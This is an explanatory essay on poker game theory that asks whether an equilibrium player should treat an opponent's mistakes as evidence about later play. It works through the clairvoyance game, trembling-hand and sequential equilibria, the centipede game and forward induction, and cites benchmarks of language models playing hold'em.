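# Whether Equilibrium Strategies in Poker Should Treat an Opponent's Mistakes as Evidence About Future Play

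## What is an equilibrium strategy in poker, and what counts as a mistake?

Poker is a family of card games in which players hold private cards and bet on having the best hand. A player can win by showing the better cards at the end or by betting until the opponent gives up, so a player with a poor hand can still win money by bluffing. Émile Borel and John von Neumann used small versions of poker to develop early game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In that theory, an equilibrium strategy for two-player poker is a way of playing that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent.

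A player can compute an equilibrium strategy without knowing anything about the opponent. But real opponents make mistakes, some of them glaring. A player who relies on an equilibrium strategy then has to decide whether to treat a mistake as evidence about how that opponent will play later, or ignore it. Words such as "mistake" and "later" can mean several things here, and they are easier to define in a game small enough to solve by hand.

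### Strategies, equilibrium and the guarantee

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses, leaving aside any fee to the house. It is also a game of imperfect information, since neither player sees the other's cards. A player therefore has to make the same choice across a whole information set, which is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, solved a game with a three-card deck, now usually a king, a queen and a jack. A player with the queen knows that the opponent has either the king or the jack, and after any given sequence of bets those two possibilities form one information set. Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, counted about 319 trillion information sets in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a version of full-size poker with fixed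 bet sizes.

A strategy assigns a probability to each available move at every information set. A mixed strategy gives more than one move a positive probability, and mixing is nearly essential in poker. In Kuhn's game, the second player should bluff exactly one time in three when holding the jack after the opponent has passed. An opponent with the queen should always call if that player bluffs more often than this, and always fold if that player bluffs less often.

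A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and an equilibrium strategy is one player's part of it. In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium yields the same average result, called the value of the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a player using an equilibrium strategy gets at least their side of the value on average against any opponent. In Kuhn's game, the value to the player who acts first is −1/18 of an ante per hand, so an equilibrium strategy limits that player's average loss to 1/18 of an ante per hand.

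Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against an opponent who plays a best response to it. For an equilibrium strategy it is zero. The strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed for limit hold'em has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. They treated anything under one thousandth as good enough, because an opponent playing perfectly against it for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years could still not reliably show a profit from the flaw. The guarantee is about average results, and actual results can differ from the average for a very long time because of luck.

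### The clairvoyance game

*The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, describes a hand of five-card stud in which one player shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8 with one card face down, and the other shows a pair of kings. The player with the low cards wins only if the hidden card is a 4 or a 9, and only that player knows whether it is. Bill Chen and Jerrod Ankenman analysed this kind of situation as the clairvoyance game in *The Mathematics of Poker* (2006), and *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) works through a version with small whole-number bets.

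Each player puts an ante of 0.50 into the pot and has 2 left to bet. Player 1 is equally likely to receive a winning or a losing hand, and knows which it is. Player 1 may check (bet nothing), bet 1 or bet 2. After a check, the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, player 2 sees only the size of the bet, and may call by matching it or fold and give up the pot. Player 1's net results are as follows, and player 2's are the same with the sign reversed.

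| Player 1 | Player 2 | Winning hand | Losing hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | – | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Bet 1 | Fold | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Bet 1 | Call | +1.50 | −1.50 |
| Bet 2 | Fold | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Bet 2 | Call | +2.50 | −2.50 |

If an equilibrium strategy mixes two moves, both must earn the same on average, since otherwise the player would drop the worse one. Each player's probabilities must therefore make the opponent indifferent between the moves the opponent mixes.

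With a losing hand, player 1 can check, which loses 0.50, or bluff with a bet of 2. If player 2 calls with probability c, the bluff earns 0.50(1 − c) − 2.50c, or 0.50 − 3c, on average, which equals the −0.50 from checking when c = 1/3. Facing a bet of 2, player 2 can fold, which loses 0.50, or call. If player 1 makes this bet with every winning hand and a fraction q of losing hands, the ratio of winning to losing hands among those bets is 1 to q. A call then earns 2.50(q − 1)/(1 + q) on average, which equals the −0.50 from folding when q = 2/3.

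So in equilibrium, player 1 bets 2 with every winning hand and two thirds of losing hands, and checks the rest, while player 2 calls a bet of 2 one third of the time. A winning hand earns player 1 an average of (1/3)(2.50) + (2/3)(0.50) = 7/6. A losing hand costs player 1 an average of 1/2, whether player 1 bluffs or checks. The average of the two results is 1/3, which is the value of the game to player 1.

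Hawrilenko's *Game Theory for Humans* gives the general rule for a bet of S times the pot. Player 1 bluffs S/(1 + S) times for every bet with a winning hand, and the opponent calls with probability 1/(1 + S). Player 1 gains on balance from larger bets, which allow more bluffs but draw fewer calls. If the rules allowed only bets of 1, the game's value would fall from 1/3 to 1/4.

Player 1 could also bet 1 but never does in equilibrium. Player 2's decision after that bet is off path, meaning that it never arises when both players follow the equilibrium. Player 2 still needs a response, because a bad one would give player 1 a reason to bet 1. Let r be the probability that player 2 calls. With a losing hand, a bet of 1 earns player 1 0.50 − 2r, which is no better than checking as long as r is at least 1/2. With a winning hand, it earns 0.50 + r, which is no better than the 7/6 from betting 2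 as long as r is at most 2/3. Any calling probability from 1/2 to 2/3 is therefore consistent with equilibrium, a result that Ferguson and Ferguson credit, in a more general form, to an unpublished 1976 paper by Cutler. All of these strategies give player 2 the same guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't determine which one to use after player 1 has bet 1.

### Wrong moves and wrong proportions

A bet of 1 is an action mistake, meaning a move that no equilibrium strategy makes in that situation. Suppose player 2 calls bets of 1 with probability 3/5, which is inside the permitted range. With a winning hand, player 1 then earns 1.10 by betting 1, compared with about 1.17 by betting 2. With a losing hand, player 1 loses 0.70 by betting 1, compared with 0.50 by checking. Any strategy that sometimes bets 1 therefore averages less than 1/3 against this opponent, so it cannot be an equilibrium strategy.

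In *Mistakes in Games*, Ganzfried (2019) defines a mistake as a strategy or action that has probability zero in every Nash equilibrium. The older test, dominance, counts an action as a mistake only if some alternative does at least as well in every case. This works in Kuhn's three-card game, where it rules out calling a bet with the jack or folding the king. In no-limit hold'em, it rules out almost nothing beyond obvious errors like folding the best possible hand to a final bet, though any good player would call many other moves bad. Ganzfried's procedure first computes the value of the game, then finds the strategy that uses the suspect move most among all those that guarantee this value. If that strategy never uses the move, the move is a mistake.

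Now suppose that player 1 bluffs with nine losing hands in ten, when equilibrium calls for two in three. This is a frequency mistake, which means choosing moves that equilibrium allows, but in the wrong proportions. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "expected value mistakes" and "frequency mistakes", and illustrates the second with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who throws at random, rock, paper and scissors all earn zero on average, so no single throw is a mistake. But a player who throws rock too often will lose to an opponent who notices.

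In the clairvoyance game, if player 1 bluffs with a fraction q of losing hands, player 1 averages 1 − q per hand against an opponent who always calls and q/2 against one who always folds. Both averages equal 1/3 at q = 2/3. If player 1 bluffs too often, at q = 9/10, an opponent who always calls reduces player 1's average to 0.10, so the exploitability is about 0.23 per hand. An equilibrium player 2 still calls one time in three and gains nothing from the extra bluffs, because player 1 loses 0.50 on average with a losing hand whether or not player 1 bluffs.

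For that reason some theorists would not call it a mistake. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, use the word only for strategies against which some equilibrium strategy earns the opponent more than the value of the game. Betting 1 is a mistake by this definition, but bluffing too often is not. The definition works for measuring what an equilibrium player wins without adapting. It is too narrow for studying what a player can learn about an opponent, because it leaves out habits worth knowing about, such as bluffing too much.

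Action mistakes are also much easier for an opponent to spot than frequency mistakes. Equilibrium play never produces a bet of 1, so a single such bet proves that player 1 has deviated from equilibrium, whatever the reason. Excessive bluffing takes longer to detect. An equilibrium player 1 bets 2 in five hands out of six, while a player who bluffs with nine losing hands in ten does so in 95% of hands. The probability of ten such bets in ten hands is about 16% for the equilibrium player and 60% for the heavy bluffer, so a run like this is some evidence of excessive bluffing but not enough to be sure.

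Unlike most action mistakes, the bet of 1 is wrong with either hand, so player 2 can recognise it without seeing the cards. Folding the king in Kuhn's game is a worse mistake, but the opponent never finds out because the card stays face down.

### Evidence about what, and about when?

Any bet can be evidence about the bettor's cards. Before the betting, player 2 gives the opponent a 1/2 probability of holding a winning hand. After an equilibrium player bets 2, that probability rises to 3/5. Poker players call a probability distribution over the opponent's hidden hands a range, and working one out requires some view of the opponent's strategy. Provost and colleagues found a clear example when they had the language model GPT-5.3 play two-player hold'em. Facing an opening bet, it re-raised with only its very best hands and called with nearly all the rest. Its re-raise therefore reveals a very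 strong hand, but only to an opponent who knows this habit.

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, built a model of poker that separates uncertainty about the opponent's strategy from uncertainty about the cards. A bet of 1 in the clairvoyance game shows why this matters. Player 2 can conclude from the bet that player 1 is not playing an equilibrium, but can learn nothing about the cards from the bet alone. The equilibrium strategy gives the bet a probability of zero with both hands, so applying Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, would mean dividing zero by zero.

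Player 2 should call if the chance that player 1 has a winning hand is below 2/3 and fold if it is above. That chance depends on why player 1 bet 1. A player who wants to bluff but is afraid of losing 2 would bet 1 with losing hands, while a player hoping to be called would do so with winning ones. Player 2 can act on a guess about this, but player 1 can exploit a fixed policy based on that guess after noticing it. Always calling a bet of 1 has an exploitability of 1/6, and always folding to it has an exploitability of 1/2.

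"Future play" is ambiguous too. It can mean later moves in the same hand. The clairvoyance game has none, since each player acts once, but hold'em has four rounds of betting. Ferguson and Ferguson also solve a version of their game with two rounds. With antes of 0.50 and a total of 2 to bet across both rounds, by their formulas, player 1 should open with a bet of about 0.62 and, if called, bet again on about 42% of bluffs. If player 1 opens with 1.50 instead, player 2 must predict the second bet of someone who has just made a mistake with the first. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, describe the standard assumption in economics that such a mistake was a very unlikely slip and will probably not happen again.

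Future play can also mean later hands. After a new deal the old cards no longer matter, and player 2 carries over only what it has learned about player 1's strategy. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to use previously played hands so that it wins more from weak opponents. How well old hands predict later play depends on how stable the opponent's strategy is. Southey and colleagues assume that the strategy stays fixed from hand to hand, but admit that this is unrealistic. They also point out that a match against a human may last no more than two or three hundred hands.

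A mistake can be evidence about a player's later moves in the same hand but not about later hands, or the reverse. For example, a player who misreads a card may play the rest of that hand on the misreading and then play the next hand flawlessly. A player who has never understood bet sizes may bet 1 all year but play soundly in every other respect.

Player 2 has a strategy that guarantees the value of the game whatever player 1 does. Player 1 has just made an action mistake, or has shown what looks like a frequency mistake over many hands. Should player 2 now expect something different from player 1 in the rest of this hand or in later hands? If so, is that expectation ever worth acting on when doing so risks part of that guarantee?

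## How much does an equilibrium strategy win from mistakes without updating on them?

An equilibrium strategy wins money from some mistakes even if the player using it never notices them, but it wins nothing from others, including some very large ones. Both kinds appear in the clairvoyance game. Suppose player 2 follows an equilibrium strategy in every hand, calling a bet of 2 one third of the time and a bet of 1 three fifths of the time. The table shows player 1's average result from each move and how far it falls short of the result from the best move with the same hand.

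| Player 1's move | Winning hand | Shortfall | Losing hand | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | +0.50 | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Bet 1 | +1.10 | 0.07 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| Bet 2 | +1.17 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

No move earns player 1 more than 7/6 with a winning hand or more than −1/2 with a losing hand, so no mixture of moves can average more than 1/3. Player 1 can't exceed that limit by playing at random or changing strategy from hand to hand, because the limit depends only on how often player 2 calls. This guarantee holds even if player 2 knows nothing about player 1, as long as player 1 can't predict which bets player 2 will call.

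Whenever the shortfall is above zero, player 2 profits without changing strategy. Suppose player 1 checks half of all winning hands. These checks happen in a quarter of all hands and cost 2/3 each, so player 1's average drops from 1/3 to 1/6, and player 2 gains the difference.

With a losing hand, however, player 1 earns the same by checking as by betting 2, so they lose nothing by bluffing more or less often. Player 2's calling rate stops player 1 from profiting by bluffing more, but it also stops player 2 from profiting when player 1 bluffs too much.

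An equilibrium player 1 wins even less from mistakes. Player 1's bluffs leave player 2 indifferent between calling and folding, so a player 2 who calls every bet, or folds to every bet, does no worse than a perfect player.

### Three opponents who earn the same

Suppose three versions of player 1 all bet 2 with every winning hand but play losing hands differently. The over-bluffer bets 2 with every losing hand, the equilibrium player with two thirds of them, and the non-bluffer with none. Against an equilibrium player 2, winning hands earn an average of 7/6, and both moves the three players use with losing hands earn −1/2. All three therefore average (1/2)(7/6) + (1/2)(−1/2) = 1/3.

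Now suppose player 2 always calls. Player 1's average results are:

- **Over-bluffer:** (1/2)(2.50) + (1/2)(−2.50) = 0
- **Equilibrium player:** (1/2)(2.50) + (1/2)[(2/3)(−2.50) + (1/3)(−0.50)] = 1/3
- **Non-bluffer:** (1/2)(2.50) + (1/2)(−0.50) = 1

The pattern reverses if player 2 always folds. The over-bluffer wins 0.50 every hand. The non-bluffer wins 0.50 with winning hands and loses 0.50 with losing hands, so it averages zero. The next table shows how much player 2 gains or loses per hand compared with playing the equilibrium strategy.

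| Player 2's strategy | Against the over-bluffer | Against the equilibrium player | Against the non-bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always call | +1/3 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Always fold | −1/6 | 0 | +1/3 |

Always calling the over-bluffer wipes out player 1's entire advantage. Over a match of 300 hands, that is worth 100 to player 2 on average, or 50 times the most that either player can bet in one hand. An equilibrium player 2 gives up all of this gain but avoids the risk of mistaking a non-bluffer for an over-bluffer, which would lose twice as much as a correct guess would win. If those are the only two possibilities, always calling is profitable only when player 2 thinks an over-bluffer is more than twice as likely as a non-bluffer, and player 2 would have to judge that from past hands.

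### Which mistakes pay automatically

A similar division exists in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If any equilibrium strategy uses a complete plan of play, such as "bet 2 with a winning hand and check with a losing one", then that plan earns the full value of the game against every equilibrium opponent. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. If the plan earned less than the value against one of them, a player using it could gain by dropping it, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

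Goldman and Tucker's theorem, restated in *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025), says that every finite zero-sum game has at least one equilibrium in which every plan that no equilibrium strategy uses earns strictly less than the value. Brandt and Fischer, in *On the Hardness and Existence of Quasi-Strict Equilibria*, show how to compute such an equilibrium with a linear program, a standard optimisation method.

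The theorem guarantees only that such an equilibrium exists, and other equilibria may not profit from some mistakes. In the clairvoyance game, if an equilibrium player 2 calls a bet of 1 exactly half the time, player 1 loses nothing by bluffing with it, and if player 2 calls exactly two thirds of the time, player 1 loses nothing by betting 1 with a winning hand. At any calling rate in between, betting 1 lowers player 1's expected winnings with either hand.

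The theorem fits the definition of a mistake that Ganzfried uses, which is something no equilibrium includes. A well-chosen equilibrium strategy profits from every such mistake, and no equilibrium strategy profits from any other plan. The over-bluffer and the non-bluffer make only frequency mistakes, so they lose nothing to an equilibrium strategy.

Ganzfried also counted mistakes in larger versions of Kuhn's three-card game. With 100 cards, each player has 400 moves across all the situations they can face, and 93 of those are mistakes. Only two of the first player's moves and three of the second player's are dominated, however large the deck. In randomly generated games with 50 strategies per player, about half of the strategies were mistakes, and none were dominated. An equilibrium strategy can therefore win from many more errors than just the dominated ones. But in the 100-card game, more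 than three quarters of the moves are not mistakes, and a player can choose among those in the wrong proportions without losing anything to an equilibrium opponent.

### Guess-the-Ace

Two equilibrium strategies can also win very different amounts from the same mistake. Miltersen and Sørensen's *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* illustrates this with a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a standard 52-card deck. Player 1 can either end the game at once, with no money changing hands, or offer $1,000 to player 2 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades.

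Player 1 can only lose by making the offer, so in equilibrium player 1 ends the game. Player 2 then never has to guess, so any plan for guessing is consistent with equilibrium, even saying that the top card is the ace of spades. If player 1 makes the offer anyway, that plan wins $1,000 with probability 1/52, while saying that the top card is not the ace of spades wins with probability 51/52. *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024) gives the average winnings as under $20 for the first plan and over $980 for the second.

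A gift is the amount an opponent gives up by not making their best move. Miltersen and Sørensen point out that an equilibrium strategy aims only for the value of the game, so a player following it may give a gift back. Goldman and Tucker's theorem does not help here, because player 1 loses money by making the offer whatever player 2 guesses. Even Ganzfried's definition does not count guessing the ace as a mistake, since some equilibrium strategies do it. Ganzfried therefore adds the term "strong mistake" for a strategy that has probability zero in every equilibrium free of weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better. Guessing the ace is a strong mistake, and equilibrium refinements, which are rules for choosing among equilibria, can also exclude it.

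The problem arises in practice. When Miltersen and Sørensen used the game theory program Gambit to solve Guess-the-Ace, it returned the strategy of guessing the ace. They also note that Alex Selby had found essentially the same problem when solving a simplified version of Texas hold'em.

Their second example is a version of three-card poker in which a player can raise a bet by another dollar. Gambit's solution has player 1 check with the best card and then, if player 2 bets, call instead of raising. Player 1 is certain to win, so raising risks nothing and would win another dollar if player 2 called. But a sensible player 2 would never call the raise, so calling and raising earn the same in equilibrium. By calling, player 1 misses the chance to profit from a mistake that player 2 has not yet made.

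### Results in full-size poker

In full-size poker, an equilibrium strategy wins a lot from bad players without adapting to them. Provost and colleagues tested programs against GTO Wizard AI, which plays close to equilibrium in two-player no-limit hold'em and does not adjust to its opponent. The table shows some of these programs' losses, corrected for luck.

| Player | Loss in big blinds per 100 hands |
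|---|---|
| Always bets everything | 381 |
| Chooses moves at random | 285 |
| Always checks or calls | 241 |
| GPT-4 | 136 |
| Always folds if possible | 65 |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16 |

For comparison, Provost and colleagues say strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 would have lost much less if it had folded every hand.

GTO Wizard AI did not win as much as it could have from the player who always folds. The two players take turns posting half a big blind and a whole one before each hand, so someone who always folds loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GTO Wizard AI won about 65, probably because it folded some of its own weak hands when it had to act first. A player who had noticed the opponent's habit would have raised with any cards and won close to the full 75. An equilibrium strategy therefore wins most of the available money in this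 case without updating, but it wins none of the available 1/3 against the non-bluffer in the clairvoyance game.

These losses measure only what Provost and colleagues call expected value mistakes. They suspect that language models are also highly exploitable, because the models mix their moves too little and so reveal too much about their cards. An opponent that never adapts cannot test this. The same limit applies to the later results in *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), which gave language models expert-written advice selected for each situation. GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard prompt to 5.7 with the advice. The model made fewer or smaller expected value mistakes, but it may have been just as easy to exploit as before.

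### Many free choices can make a costly habit

Human players can run into the same problem when they practise with a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies and estimates how much each decision loses. The professional player Phil Galfond gives an example in *A Pile of Non-Mistakes* (2026). A solver rates a bluff in the last round of betting as worth about zero, the same as not bluffing. The player finds the bluff uncomfortable and skips it, then does the same in many similar situations. By the solver's estimates, the player loses almost nothing. But the player now bluffs too rarely, and an attentive opponent can respond by folding more often to large bets.

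The non-bluffer in the clairvoyance game is an extreme case. Against an opponent who always folds, player 1's average falls from 1/3 at the equilibrium bluffing rate to 1/4 if player 1 bluffs with half of losing hands, and to zero if player 1 never bluffs. A solver that rates one decision at a time would report no loss in any of these cases, because the weakness is in the player's whole range.

Whether a betting habit loses money depends on whether opponents notice it. In *From Mistakes to Greatness*, Galfond imagines a player who bets 80% of the pot with one type of good hand and 75% with every other hand worth betting. An opponent who notices the pattern can exploit it, but if nobody notices, the player makes slightly more money with that type of hand.

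Galfond (2026) also argues in *Why I'm More Exploitable Than You* that playing close to equilibrium can create false confidence, because players who refuse to adjust may have smaller weaknesses than others, but those weaknesses stay in the same place. Galfond claims to be more exploitable in theory than most professional opponents, but harder to exploit in practice because of frequent changes in strategy. Galfond bases this on experience as a player and coach, not on measurement. Galfond's argument also suggests that how much player 2 can win from a non-bluffer depends on whether that player keeps skipping bluffs.

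## Is a mistake a one-off slip or a sign of how the opponent will play?

How likely an opponent is to repeat a mistake depends on what caused it. When player 1 opens with 1.50 instead of about 0.62 in the two-round clairvoyance game, player 2 can explain the bet in at least four ways.

The bet may be a slip, in which player 1 meant to bet 0.62 but pressed the wrong button, so the second bet should be sound. It may also come from a lasting weakness, such as a poor grasp of bet sizes, in which case the second bet will probably be wrong too. Or it may be part of a sound plan that player 2 did not foresee. If player 1 has noticed that player 2 folds too often to large bets, a large bet makes sense. It may also be a deception, a cheap error that makes player 1 look weak and tempts player 2 into a costly adjustment later.

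A single bet can't show which explanation is true. Equilibrium theory usually settles the matter by assuming a slip.

### Trembles that never repeat

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, wanted to exclude equilibria that prescribe foolish moves in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. Selten's solution was to make every situation reachable. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, describes the construction. At each information set, the player suffers a bout of "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε, and during such a lapse may make any available move. The player's actual probability of making a particular move is then

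(1 − ε) × (intended probability of the move) + ε × (probability of the move during a lapse).

All players choose their intended strategies knowing that everyone, including themselves, will sometimes lapse. Game theorists call these lapses trembles. A perfect equilibrium is a set of intended strategies that the players' choices approach as trembles become rarer and rarer.

Selten also assumes that trembles at different information sets are independent, even when they belong to the same player. If a player trembles with probability 1/1000 at each decision, then after ten trembles in a row the probability of another is still 1/1000, the same as for someone who has played perfectly so far. As the tremble probability ε shrinks to zero, player 2 therefore expects perfect play even from someone who has just made ten mistakes.

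We can picture a mistake as a one-off slip by replacing each player with a team of agents, one for each information set, who all want the same result. One agent's blunder is then no reason to expect worse play from the others. Van Damme calls the underlying assumption "persistent rationality" and notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out in 1944 how strong it is.

### Beliefs about the cards

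A tremble can be evidence about the opponent's cards, but not about their next move. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require each player to hold a belief at every information set, including those that equilibrium play never reaches. The belief assigns a probability to each position in the set, and the player's strategy must be the best one for the rest of the game given that belief.

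To avoid dividing zero by zero, Kreps and Wilson consider a sequence of strategies that give every move a positive probability and converge to the equilibrium. They apply Bayes' rule to each strategy and take the limit of the results.

In the one-round clairvoyance game, suppose player 1 accidentally bets 1 with probability 2ε when holding a winning hand and ε when holding a losing one. After a bet of 1, the probability of a winning hand is 2/3, however small ε is. Player 2 is then indifferent between calling and folding, and so is willing to call between 1/2 and 2/3 of the time, as equilibrium requires. If slips were equally common with both hands, the probability of a winning hand would be 1/2 and player 2 would always call. Player 1 could then profit by betting 1 with winning hands. Player 2's belief about player 1's hand therefore has to fit the equilibrium, whether or not real players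 slip in those proportions.

Kreps and Wilson gave a more intuitive justification for the beliefs in sequential equilibrium, which is that a surprised player forms a new hypothesis about how the opponents are playing. But Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that some beliefs allowed by the definition don't fit any single hypothesis. Van Damme raises a more basic problem. A player who has adopted a new hypothesis about the opponent's strategy should respond to that strategy, but in a sequential equilibrium the player keeps responding to the old one.

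### The objection from the centipede game

Critics of the slip assumption often use the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The payoffs below are close to those of a version in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games* (Ben-Porath, 1992). Unlike poker, this game is not zero-sum, and both players do better if it lasts to the end than if it stops at once.

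| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1 stops at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at move 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At move 4, player 2 prefers 4 to 3 and stops. Player 1 expects this and stops at move 3 to get 3 instead of 2. Player 2 therefore stops at move 2, and player 1 stops at move 1.

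Suppose that player 1 continues at move 1 after all. Player 2 can stop and get 2. If player 2 continues, player 2 gets 1 if player 1 stops at move 3 and 4 if player 1 continues again. If p is the probability that player 1 continues again, continuing is worth 1 + 3p to player 2 on average, which is better than stopping when p is above 1/3. Ben-Porath offers three explanations for player 1's move, and a slip in Selten's sense is a fourth.

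| Why player 1 continued | p | Player 2's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Close to 0 | Stop, for 2 |
| Weakness: player 1 moves at random | 1/2 | Continue, for 2.5 on average |
| Plan: player 1 thinks player 2 moves at random | 1 | Continue, for 4 |
| Deception: player 1 wants to seem to move at random | 0 | Stop, for 2 |

The third explanation works because if player 1 thinks player 2 moves at random, player 1 expects to get 3.5 on average by continuing at move 3 and only 3 by stopping.

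If player 2 would react to the surprise by continuing, then player 1 was right to continue at move 1, because player 1 can then stop at move 3 and earn 3 instead of 1. The case for calling that move a mistake therefore depends on player 2 not treating it as evidence of weakness. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that a rational player stays on the equilibrium path because of what would happen after leaving it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence of irrationality. Binmore defends an equilibrium of a three-move centipede game in which player 1 stops at once but player 2 would have continued with probability 1/3. With the payoffs above, that probability makes player 1 indifferent at move 1, since a one-in-three chance of 3 is worth the same as a certain 1.

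Reny (1995) shows in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* that players can't maintain common belief in rationality through every possible course of play. Common belief in rationality means that everyone believes that everyone is rational, believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Van Damme also lists Basu and Rosenthal among the critics of assuming that a player who has made irrational moves is still rational.

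Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) by proving that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, the game ends as backward induction predicts. Binmore objects that the result, by Aumann's own account, does not cover what players would do if someone departed from the predicted path. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* defends backward induction on the weaker assumption that common belief in rationality lasts only until somebody makes an irrational move. Both arguments support stopping at move 1, but neither establishes what player 2 should do if player 1 has already continued.

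Ben-Porath's answer does cover that case. If common certainty of rationality holds only at the start, a four-move game like this one can end at any of the first three moves. If the players are also certain that there is a small chance of a mistake in carrying out each move, backward induction works again, because player 2 can attribute an unexpected move to a slip and still believe that player 1 reasons well. Ben-Porath could not find an attractive set of assumptions that gave the same result without such mistakes. Treating a mistake as a slip therefore requires an assumption about how people make errors, in addition to rationality.

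### Looking for a good reason first

Forward induction assumes that an unexpected move had a purpose. Kohlberg and Mertens developed the idea in the 1980s, and van Damme illustrates it with a game adapted from one by Kohlberg. Player 1 can end the game with a payoff of 2, leaving player 2 with nothing. Otherwise, both players choose A or B at the same time. If both choose A, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

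In one perfect equilibrium, player 1 takes a certain payoff of 2 because both players would choose B if the game went on. If player 1 plays on anyway, player 2 assumes it was a slip and chooses B. But player 1 has no reason to turn down 2 and then choose B, which yields at most 1. Only A could yield more than 2, so player 2 should expect A and choose it too. Player 1 can foresee this, so playing on is the right choice rather than a mistake.

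Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, define forward induction precisely. A player strongly believes something if they believe it at the start and keep believing it until the evidence rules it out. Player 2 can strongly believe that player 1 is rational, and then assume player 1 is as strategically sophisticated as the moves so far allow. In the centipede game, the most sophisticated explanation for player 1's first move is that player 1 hoped player 2 would continue and planned to stop at move 3. Player 2 should therefore stop at move 2. Stopping there is also the right reply if player 1's first move was a slip, though for a different reason.

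In other games, the two approaches recommend different replies. Panov (2014), in *A Theory of “Interspection” in Games*, assumes that slips never happen, so a poor move shows that a player is less sophisticated than expected. Panov applies this to a game from a textbook by Myerson. Player 1 can take 2 at once. If player 1 declines, player 2 can either end the game and take 7 or go on to a final round, where player 1 chooses between a safe option and a gamble and player 2 has an obvious best choice. If player 2 makes that choice, the safe option gives 1 to player 1 and 8 to player 2, and the gamble gives 0 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Player 1 gets 9 from the gamble only if player 2 makes the wrong choice.

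Player 1 should take the 2. If player 1 declines it by accident, player 2 can expect player 1 to choose the safe option next, so player 2 should go on and get 8. But the only good reason for player 1 to decline on purpose is to try for the 9, and in that case player 2 should take the 7. Compared with taking the 7, going on gains player 2 1 if the move was a slip and loses 6 if it wasn't, so player 2 should go on only if more than 6/7 sure that it was a slip.

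Forward induction is less helpful with the bet of 1 in the clairvoyance game. Player 1 can rationally make this bet hoping for a call or hoping for a fold, but these motives imply opposite things about player 1's cards.

Deception is easiest to explain when players meet repeatedly. In Selten's chain-store game, which van Damme also discusses, a shop owner faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, one after another. The owner gets 3 if the competitor stays out, 1 if they share the market and 0 if the owner starts a price war. Backward induction implies that the owner should never fight. But a price war lowers the owner's payoff by only 1, and each competitor it scares away raises it by 2. Later models added a tiny chance that the owner prefers fighting. When many towns remain, that chance makes fighting sensible even for an owner who doesn't prefer it, so an apparent mistake can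 be a way to build a reputation.

### When one error predicts another

Player 2 can also ignore the opponent's motives and ask how much one error raises the chance of another. Suppose each player has an error rate t, the probability of an error at any one decision, and a player's errors are independent once t is fixed. Player 2 doesn't know the opponent's t, but knows how t varies among players.

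The probability that a randomly chosen player makes an error at one decision is the average of t, written E[t]. The probability of errors at two given decisions is the average of t squared, E[t²]. The chance of a second error after a first is therefore

E[t²] / E[t] = mean of t + (variance of t) / (mean of t).

The second form follows because the variance equals E[t²] minus the square of the mean. If every player has the same error rate, the variance is zero and player 2 learns nothing from the first error, as in Selten's model. If error rates differ, an error always raises the chance of another, because error-prone players commit more than their share of errors.

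Suppose that 90% of players make errors 1% of the time and the other 10% make them 30% of the time. An unknown player's chance of an error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 3.9%. The chance of errors on two decisions in a row is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.30², or 0.909%. Dividing this by 3.9% gives the chance of a second error after a first, about 23%. After one error, the probability that the opponent is in the error-prone group rises from 10% to about 77%.

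A good record can cancel this effect. If the same opponent made ten sound decisions before the error, the chance of another error is about 3.7%, slightly lower than for a stranger. Error-prone players rarely get through ten decisions without a mistake, so the opponent is probably a careful player who slipped.

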